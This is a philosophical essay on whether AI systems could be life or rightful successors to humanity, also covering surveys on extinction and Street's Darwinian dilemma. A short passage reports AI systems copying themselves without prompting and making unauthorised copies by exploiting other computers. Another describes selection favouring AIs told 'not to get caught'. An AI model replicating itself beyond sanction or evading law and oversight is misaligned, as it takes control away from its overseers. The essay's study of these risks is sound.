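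This definition is broad. If a kicked pebble knocks others in the same direction, they are technically its descendants, though friction soon stops the process. A novel that inspires similar novels also has descendants. Hanson accepts these cases but does not think all descendants deserve equal indulgence. They deserve more if they inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants, and are more likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs do well by these criteria because they are already taking in nearly as much of our culture as they can, and he calls the encoding of human traits in DNA "a temporary choice".

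AIs that replaced us would meet these criteria less well than Hanson suggests. Our children are also our descendants, so machines that left them no room to live would do badly on the harm criterion. Machines able to run the world would also soon stop needing our support. His criteria therefore make a better case for welcoming AIs that live alongside our children than for letting AIs replace them.

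Readers of the essay objected that even literal descent in this sense carries no moral weight. One pointed out that people rarely value descendants simply for being descendants, and that they love particular people and care about humanity because of traits that humans share. Another said that using one word for both children and AIs gives nobody a reason to transfer their concern from children to AIs.

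The objection seems right. A man who beats his son, who then grows up to beat his own children, has passed on a tendency in the way Hanson describes, and nobody wants that line to continue. Hanson could answer that the line fares badly by his criteria because it harms other descendants. But then he would be rejecting it because of the harm, which we could have counted without mentioning descent. His concept of descent is also too broad for people who care about ancestry. In Panickssery's story, the llamas that took over from the chimpanzees would count as their descendants if they had picked up enough chimpanzee habits.

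### Life as the capacity to evolve

Machines might also share a biological purpose by being alive. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but NASA has long used the working definition "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) credits the wording to a 1994 text by the biochemist Gerald Joyce and asks whether AI systems could meet the definition.

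The definition fits populations better than individuals. A mule cannot have young and a single rabbit cannot evolve, yet both are alive. Kicking a mule is wrong, probably because it hurts the mule, which has nothing to do with evolution. Anyone who thinks that the capacity to evolve gives a creature moral standing has to explain why kicking the mule is still wrong.

Taken literally, the word "chemical" excludes every computer program. Hintze drops it because researchers in artificial life study life as it could be, as well as life as we know it. "Self-sustaining" also seems to exclude AI systems, since they run on machines they did not make. Hintze replies that no organism supplies everything it needs. People have to eat certain amino acids their bodies cannot produce, and viruses rely on the machinery of the cells they infect. Many biologists would say this dependence is why viruses are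 not alive, although they evolve very quickly. Whether an AI system could be alive therefore depends partly on how we choose to use the word. It is a factual question whether any AI system evolves, and the answer differs for exact copying, for variation that people select, and for reproduction without human control.

### Copying and breeding

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with access to the file of weights can copy it, and some AI systems can copy their own. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. But Hintze points out that exact copies do not evolve, because selection needs differences to work on.

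Developers also produce variation and select from it. In AlphaEvolve, a system announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, and automatic tests select the changes that work best. The programs improve over many rounds, but Hintze notes that the language model only supplies the mutations and does not reproduce. Planners have used similar methods to improve bus timetables, which are not alive.

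Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that natural selection can apply to AI systems even if they have no offspring. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he applies Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection to them: AI systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some designs spread further than others. He gives the example of web browsers. As users abandoned Internet Explorer, Microsoft moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Google Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even though browsers don't reproduce.

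Hendrycks fears that competition will favour selfish AIs. By "selfish" he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it.

He means this as a warning, and one of his examples shows that an idea can spread successfully and still be far from valuable. Nazism spread quickly from mind to mind and led to the deaths of millions of people, including millions of the Germans it claimed to benefit. If the general theory of selection applies to ideas, as both he and Hanson believe, Nazism was for a time a very successful lineage, but that success doesn't show that it had a purpose worth fulfilling.

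The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares the evolution of AI systems so far to animal domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the example of dogs, whose breeders usually stop aggressive animals from having puppies. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely and choose their own mates. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that AI systems remain domesticated as long as people set the tests and decide which systems get copied. *The Selfish Machine* makes the same case against Hendrycks but agrees with him that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

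Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in April 2026, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control selection, from "ecosystem" settings, where nobody does. Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks they exaggerate how close the ecosystem setting is. Müller and colleagues reply that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and rare catastrophic failures may not appear in their tests.

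It may also be hard to tell when breeding has ended. Rana and Singh (2026) argue reasonably in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction without measurable thresholds. A company that let an AI system design its own next version, test it and decide whether to keep it would have given up most of a breeder's role, even if an employee still formally approved the result.

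### Language models that reproduce

Hintze has produced small language models that reproduce and evolve without a breeder. The design follows the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself. The machine follows the description to build its offspring and also copies the description into it.

In Hintze's experiment, the description is a computer program 1,791 characters long. A closed software environment runs the program, which builds a new language model and trains it to output the same program. The environment then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", the model outputs the program, and the cycle starts again. The output sometimes contains errors, which are the mutations.

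Hintze followed one line for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each. Of the 60, 43 were exact copies and 17 had mutations, all fatal. One mutant saved its model under the wrong file name, so the environment could not find it. Hintze then added comments to the program, which the model copies but which do nothing when the program runs. This time one mutant survived. The word "ever" had become "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its children inherited the error.

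In later experiments, selection made the models copy themselves more accurately, and one line evolved to perform a simple task, catching falling blocks, perfectly. One population died out after a type that was easy to produce but sterile spread through it, much as the mutant soil bacteria destroyed some of their own populations. In other populations, the models changed their weights directly, and evolution stopped when they reduced their mutation rate to zero, which no organism can do.

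These models had at most about 1.2 million weights, far too few to hold a conversation. Hintze also tried to have a very small but real chatbot teach its successor. It passed on the description almost perfectly but only part of its knowledge, and training was too demanding to raise a whole population this way. Hintze concludes that tiny language models can already evolve, but that large, capable ones are not yet doing so. Even the tiny ones rely on an environment that runs and trains them, as a virus relies on its host. An AI wrote the first program at Hintze's request.

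*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a comment published in 2022, argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human help. Its author recalls that Marvin Minsky and others once tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed us. He is right that an evolving line of machines would need to reproduce, but machines could replace us without evolving. For example, a single automated factory could make identical wise and contented robots for a million years. Someone who valued only reproduction and adaptation would have to think that something essential had ended, while someone who cared about wisdom or contentment might not mind that the robots never changed.

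### Whether a thermos has a good of its own

Environmental philosophers such as Lawrence Johnson hold that drought is bad for an oak, although the oak wants nothing. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, describes a "central dogma" of their field, that organisms have goods of their own which deserve moral consideration and artefacts do not. Together with Ronald Sandler, he argues that half of this dogma is hard to defend. Basl and Sandler (2013), in *The good of non-sentient entities*, begin with organisms that feel nothing:

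1. A maple's leaves and roots are there because similar parts helped its ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. A thing whose parts are there because of what they do is directed towards goals.
3. A thing directed towards goals has a good of its own. What helps it to reach them is good for it, and what hinders it is bad for it.
4. So a maple has a good of its own. Sunlight is good for it and acid rain is bad for it, whether or not anyone cares about maples.

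The first two steps rely on the selected-effect theory of functions, but the same reasoning applies to a thermos. A thermos has a lid because a designer selected it for its effect, which is to keep the heat in. By the second step, the thermos is directed towards a goal, and by the third, it has a good of its own. The same argument applies to nearly every wheelbarrow, clock and computer.

Basl and Sandler look for a difference between maples and thermoses that would avoid this result. They argue that pointing out that maples are alive doesn't help unless something about being alive explains why that matters. Responding to changes can't be the difference, because computers do that too, such as when they speed up their fans as they get hot. A natural origin also seems irrelevant. If biologists built a bacterium from scratch with only the genes it needed to live, taking away its food would be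 as bad for it as for any other bacterium.

A thermos differs from wild organisms in having only the goals that people gave it. Basl and Sandler argue that a goal can be one's own even if others are responsible for it. They imagine parents who shape their child's genes and upbringing so that she wants to be a musician, and the goal is still hers. Similarly, people bred some dogs to catch rats, but breaking a leg is still bad for such a dog. These examples are weak because the child has desires and the dog feels pain, so both would have a good of their own even without a function. Basl and Sandler's blueberry bush is a better example, because growers bred it for their own benefit and alkaline soil still seems bad for the bush as well as for the growers. However, the bush's wild ancestors also had parts that served their own survival, and a thermos has no such ancestors.

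Basl and Sandler accept that artefacts have goods of their own. To make this seem less strange, they suggest that rusting would still be bad for our cars after humans went extinct. Joel Feinberg, who said that running out of oil is no tragedy for a car, would have concluded that the argument fails for maples too, because it implies that cars have a good of their own.

Basl and Sandler do not claim that a thermos has moral standing. They think that a thing needs a good of its own to have moral standing, but that having one is not enough. If a good based on functions were enough, thermoses and mousetraps would have moral standing. Almost everyone will prefer to say that it isn't enough, but then a maple needs something more, and so does any creature whose claim to moral standing rests only on the fact that selection shaped it to reproduce.

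One could avoid the choice by insisting that only natural selection counts, as the philosopher Gary Varner does. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, thinks this reply fails because Varner does not explain why natural selection should create a good when deliberate selection does not. Under his test, a bacterium designed by biologists would also have no good of its own. Crystals in clay, which clearly have no good of their own, might pass the test, since some philosophers think they can meet the conditions for natural selection. Moosavi believes that biocentrists, who hold that all living things have interests, can exclude artefacts if they stop trying to reduce functions to something else, such as a history of selection. She admits that the argument then achieves less.

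### Self-maintenance and ways of life

A more promising difference is that a maple maintains itself. Its roots supply the leaves with water, and the leaves supply the roots with sugar. A thermos does nothing to maintain or repair itself. Organisational theories, which tie functions to self-maintenance, build on this difference.

Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of purpose, which philosophers now call extrinsic and intrinsic (Nahas, 2025, *Organisms as Agents*). A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which comes from the people who make and use it. An organism has an intrinsic purpose because it grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity, and each of its parts exists for the sake of the others.

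Nahas argues that many twentieth-century thinkers went wrong by treating organisms like designed machines, including Norbert Wiener and his colleagues, who explained purpose by negative feedback. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, but it has this target only because someone wants the room warm. Nahas thinks that a goal must belong to an agent, and that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life through many coordinated activities. A squirrel gathers nuts, builds a nest and watches for hawks, and these activities make sense together as a squirrel's life. A tool's function depends on what it contributes to some agent's goal, so we cannot explain the squirrel's purposes by comparing it to a tool.

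This gives a good reason to reject Basl and Sandler's second step. The lid of a thermos serves a goal, but the goal belongs to the person who wants hot coffee, not to the thermos. Today's AI systems are harder to classify because some carry out long tasks with little supervision, but they do not maintain themselves. People replace the broken drives in their data centres, keep the electricity on and make their chips.

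A machine that could do all this would be much harder to exclude. Suppose engineers send a group of robots to an asteroid. The robots collect sunlight, mine metal, make every part they need, replace the parts that wear out and build new robots. Their solar panels power the workshop that makes the panels. After ten thousand years the engineers and their civilisation are gone, and it would be odd to say that the panels still work for the engineers. The robots would grow in number, repair themselves and reproduce, which are the activities Kant thought set organisms apart. They might also have a way of life in Nahas's sense, since that idea does not require an agent to be made of cells.

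A defender of the distinction could set a stricter standard, and already has a reason to. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and Moosavi notes that critics have accused self-maintenance theories of implying that flames and hurricanes have interests. The stricter standard could require that a system make its own parts and regulate itself when conditions change. This would exclude the flame but not the robots on the asteroid. Requiring carbon chemistry or cellular ancestry would exclude the robots, but neither has any obvious connection with whether a system works for its own sake.

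Even if self-maintenance determines whose purposes a thing serves, it may not give anyone a reason to respect those purposes. A tuberculosis bacterium maintains itself very well, but a doctor prescribing antibiotics need not weigh its interests against the patient's. If it would be wrong to destroy the robots on the asteroid, that is probably because they feel something or care about their lives, not because they maintain themselves. Whether artificial successors could be conscious is a separate question.

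### A dilemma for opponents of replacement

Suppose a woman opposes handing the Earth over to machines because living things exist to reproduce and adapt. If she thinks anything that reproduces and adapts has this purpose, then the robots on the asteroid would have it too. They might fulfil it better than we do, since they could spread to airless worlds and change their own design within days, in which case her argument would support the handover.

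She could instead exclude the robots by saying that the purpose belongs only to things made of cells, but she would then need to explain why cells matter. The usual explanations appeal to selection or self-maintenance, but selection can act on programs as well as on genes, and a machine could in principle maintain itself. She might say that she values the kind of life we belong to. That is a respectable view, close to those of Cohen and Williams, but it does not need a theory of biological purpose.

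Her best reply is that each kind of thing has the purpose of continuing its own kind, so humans exist to produce humans and the robots exist to produce robots. Machines then could not fulfil our purpose, however well they fulfilled their own. She could add that if nobody builds the robots, no robot's purpose goes unfulfilled. But once the robots exist, their purpose has the same basis as ours, and she has no biological reason to put ours first. She also still has to show that it is good for a kind to continue itself, which is hard to believe of the malaria parasite.

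The premise that only reproduction and adaptation matter is also a poor reason to welcome machines as the next stage of adaptation. Hintze's smallest programs reproduce, inherit mutations and respond to selection. By that premise, a planet covered in computers running such programs would be a worthy successor to humanity, even if the programs only competed to copy themselves more accurately.

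## What people judge about extinction, and whether evolved attachments count as evidence

Most people who want humanity to continue want this because they feel that its end would be terrible, not because of a theory of biological purpose. Psychologists have begun to measure this feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether it is evidence that extinction would be bad, since natural selection may explain why we have it.

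### Experiments on how bad extinction seems

Parfit predicted that most people would reject his view that killing everyone is far worse than killing nearly everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 people in Britain. The control group considered three outcomes:

1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
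3. A catastrophe immediately kills 100 per cent of the world's population.

Schubert and colleagues used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who chose the order above then said whether the difference between the first two outcomes or between the last two was greater "in terms of badness". Only 50 of 213 people chose the last two, which the researchers counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

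Four other groups saw altered versions. One group read that the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. A second read that they killed nobody but left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children. A third read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. A fourth read that humanity, if it survived, would last a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

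Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
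|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was correct, but the low figures for the control version do not show that most people gave the future no weight. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and the second would kill 1.6 billion more. Someone who counts every death equally will find the second difference greater only if they think losing the whole future is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as four billion deaths would still find the first difference greater, as most people did.

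### Whether people value the species or the lives in it

Schubert and colleagues think that most participants concentrated on the victims. People feel less for dying zebras than for dying humans, and the sterilised people are still alive, so in both versions the victims distract less from the end of the species. The British results fit this explanation well. In the American sample, the effect of sterilisation was slightly too small to be statistically significant.

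People probably value zebras mainly as a species and human beings mainly as individuals, rather than valuing the zebra species more than humanity. Many people who would shrug at news that a lion had killed a zebra would be upset to learn that zebras had gone extinct.

The results from the utopian version suggest that the quality of future lives matters a great deal. Someone who valued only the continued existence of *Homo sapiens* would have little reason to answer differently when told that the future would be happy. But participants given this version also read that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, which the control group had to guess, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some may have responded to these details rather than to the happiness.

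In every version, human extinction leaves nobody to enjoy the future, so participants who care about happy lives of any kind would answer the same way as those who care only about human lives. Adding a version in which conscious machines live in the utopia after humans are gone could distinguish the two groups.

In both public samples, people who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to this view. That is possible, but someone can be good at puzzles without being good at judging what matters. The researchers recruited a further sample, of people devoted to reducing existential risk, through a newsletter and social media groups connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they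 can. Many of them had probably met Parfit's argument before, so the high figures in this group are not independent support for the view either.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more directly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024, all online. In 2024 they asked whether it would be good, bad or neither "if humanity went extinct (such that no human being will ever live anymore)" within a century. In each sample, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction would be bad, fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

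On average, participants thought that extinction would be bad even if it were painless, and worse if it were painful. Of the reasons Coleman and colleagues listed, participants gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first reason does not clearly favour the survival of *Homo sapiens*, because machines might preserve our progress. Most participants also pictured a catastrophe full of suffering, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would think of a peaceful end.

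The answers also depend on how researchers ask. In the 2022 American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. The training made no difference to how much priority people gave preventing extinction.

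### Surveys about artificial successors

In July 2021, Daily Nous announced a survey on human extinction by Torres and Bruce Tonn, open to philosophy professors and students. It had about 50 questions, some about *Homo sapiens* becoming a new posthuman species. Torres and Tonn do not seem to have published the results. Readers found problems with the wording. The statement that a world without humanity "would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be good in itself or better than a world with people. Another reader answered "neither agree nor disagree" to perhaps most of the questions because he thought nobody could know enough about the future to answer them.

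No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a representative sample of the public, or of AI researchers, whether it would be acceptable for artificial successors to replace humans, though several have asked related questions.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A researcher who said 5 per cent might dread that outcome or, like Richard Sutton, think that humanity should not resist succession by AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival.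 This suggests they would not welcome extinction, but the poll doesn't show whether they fear dying or the absence of human beings afterwards.

The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer by asking just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as hopeful. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Most of these people would probably also reject the replacement of humans by AI, but someone could hate the idea of living under machines and not much mind if machines took over after humans were gone.

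Consciousness seems to affect how people think machines should be treated. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports answers from 765 members of the US public to questions about the treatment of various beings and things. About 22 per cent answered favourably for AI without subjective experience, 43 per cent for AI with it, and 91 per cent for animals. So a survey question about machines replacing humans would have to specify whether the machines were conscious, and that nobody died early or gave up having children against their will. Otherwise people might be objecting to the violence or coercion.

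### The Darwinian dilemma

Even if nine people in ten rejected the replacement of humanity by happy machines, they might be wrong. Wide agreement is good evidence when people have reached it independently, but a hundred newspapers printing the same news agency story are no better evidence than one. Coleman and colleagues found similar views in the United States and China, but these may come from the evolutionary history that people in both countries share, in which case they aren't independent.

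In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street turned this kind of doubt into an argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone feels about them or would feel after careful reflection.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If there are independent truths about value, either selection had no relation to them or it led our ancestors towards them.
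3. If it had no relation to them, our values match the truth only by luck, and most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it led our ancestors towards them, then grasping these truths must have helped our ancestors to reproduce. But there is a better explanation of why we have our values, and it does not mention such truths.
5. So realists cannot explain how selection is related to truths about value, and we should give up realism.

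In support of the first step, Street points out that an animal inclined to feed its young would leave more descendants than one inclined to attack them. She thinks selection acted on such inclinations long before anyone could state a moral judgement, and that our judgements grew out of them. Male lions often kill cubs they did not father, and if we had evolved more as lions did, our morality would probably be different. She admits that the details are speculative, but the general claim is hard to deny.

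For the third step, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. It would reach Bermuda only by chance. She argues that reflecting on our values wouldn't let us steer reliably if selection has distorted all of them, because we can test a value only against our other values.

The fourth step compares two explanations. On the tracking account, parents who saw that their children mattered had more surviving descendants because they had grasped a truth. On what Street calls the adaptive link account, a parent's sense that a hungry child must be fed works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It connects a situation with a useful response, and the child survives whether or not there is any independent truth about what parents ought to do. The adaptive link account is simpler, and it explains why we hold these particular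 values.

### Who can use the argument

Street is arguing about what makes things valuable, so she does not conclude that children are worthless. But a successionist might borrow part of her argument to say that people are attached to humanity only because evolution made them favour their own kind, so they should set the feeling aside and ask what is really valuable.

Selection rarely favours what is good for a species, so it explains love of one's children much better than it explains concern for *Homo sapiens*. Concern for people ten thousand years from now more likely came from thought and discussion that extended family feeling and group loyalty. The experiments fit this account, since most participants thought first of the victims, and participants gave the long future more weight when reminded of it. Street's argument still applies to this concern, because the reflection that produced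 it began from evolved feelings.

A successionist who dismisses our attachment to humanity because it evolved also needs a value that the same argument doesn't undermine. Happiness, the obvious candidate, is open to it too, because natural selection explains our attitudes to pleasure and pain at least as well as it explains our loyalties. Animals that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive and reproduce.

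Street applies her argument to pain. Suppose a drug makes a patient with a broken leg enjoy the sensation he used to hate. If the sensation is still pain, it is hard to believe that he has a reason to stop it for its own sake, though he has other reasons to let the leg heal. If it is no longer pain because he no longer minds it, then pain is bad partly because of the attitude of the creature that feels it. Either way, she argues, pain is not bad independently of all our attitudes.

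A realist could accept this and say that pain is still bad whatever anyone believes about it. That seems reasonable, and we may have better evidence that pain is bad than that loyalty is good, because a woman who burns her hand needs no theory to know that the pain is bad for her. But to conclude from this that humanity should let billions of happy machines replace it, she would also have to believe that everyone's happiness counts equally and that we have reason to create more happy beings.

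In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that the debunking argument does not undermine impartial concern for everyone, because natural selection would hardly favour people who cared as much for strangers as for their own children. If that is a good reason to trust impartiality, it is nearly as good a reason to trust concern for humanity's distant future, which is also hard to explain by selection.

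The evolutionary challenge to valuing happiness also applies to knowledge. Curiosity helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, so selection can explain why we value understanding, which Sutton hopes will go on without us. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, sets out a common reply to Street's argument. If the argument shows that our reasons for acting depend on our attitudes, it also shows that our reasons for believing do. Whether fossils are a reason to believe in evolution would then depend on our attitudes, a conclusion many philosophers find absurd.

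A defender of Street can answer part of this. Someone who correctly believes that a lion is behind a bush is more likely to escape, partly because the lion is really there. Selection therefore favoured many true beliefs about the world, and we can trust our eyes without trusting all our feelings. But this reply doesn't cover the judgement that we ought to believe what the evidence supports, because that judgement is normative and not a belief about our surroundings. Anyone who uses evolutionary biology to debunk other people's values relies on it too.

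Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends realism by arguing that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. If he is right, the fact that selection favoured an attachment need not count against it. But selection probably also favoured hostility to strangers, so a realist would still need a way to tell which evolved feelings track the truth.

### If value depends on valuers

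Street's own answer is to deny that there are truths about value independent of what people value. On one version she describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so after testing all her values against one another. Evolution supplied many of the values she started with, but there is no independent truth that they could fail to match. On this view, learning why selection favoured parental love gives a mother no reason to love her son less.

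Someone loyal to humanity can say the same. Street's argument does little to threaten Bernard Williams's view, because he never claimed that humanity matters to the universe. On this view, people can still be mistaken. Street's example is a man who thinks he has a reason to treat members of another group worse. He is wrong if that judgement would not survive scrutiny in light of his other values. Similarly, a preference for humans would probably fail this test if it led someone to torture conscious machines, but it might well pass if it led her not to build them.

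If Street is right, surveys have a clearer use as a guide to what people would value on reflection. They are only a rough guide, since a short reminder about the long term doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

The disadvantage is that loyalty to humanity then gives no reason to anyone who does not share it. If Sutton examined all his values and still cared about intelligence wherever it occurs, with no preference for the human kind, the rest of us could argue with him, outvote him and refuse to let him act on his view, but we could not say he had overlooked a fact about what is valuable.
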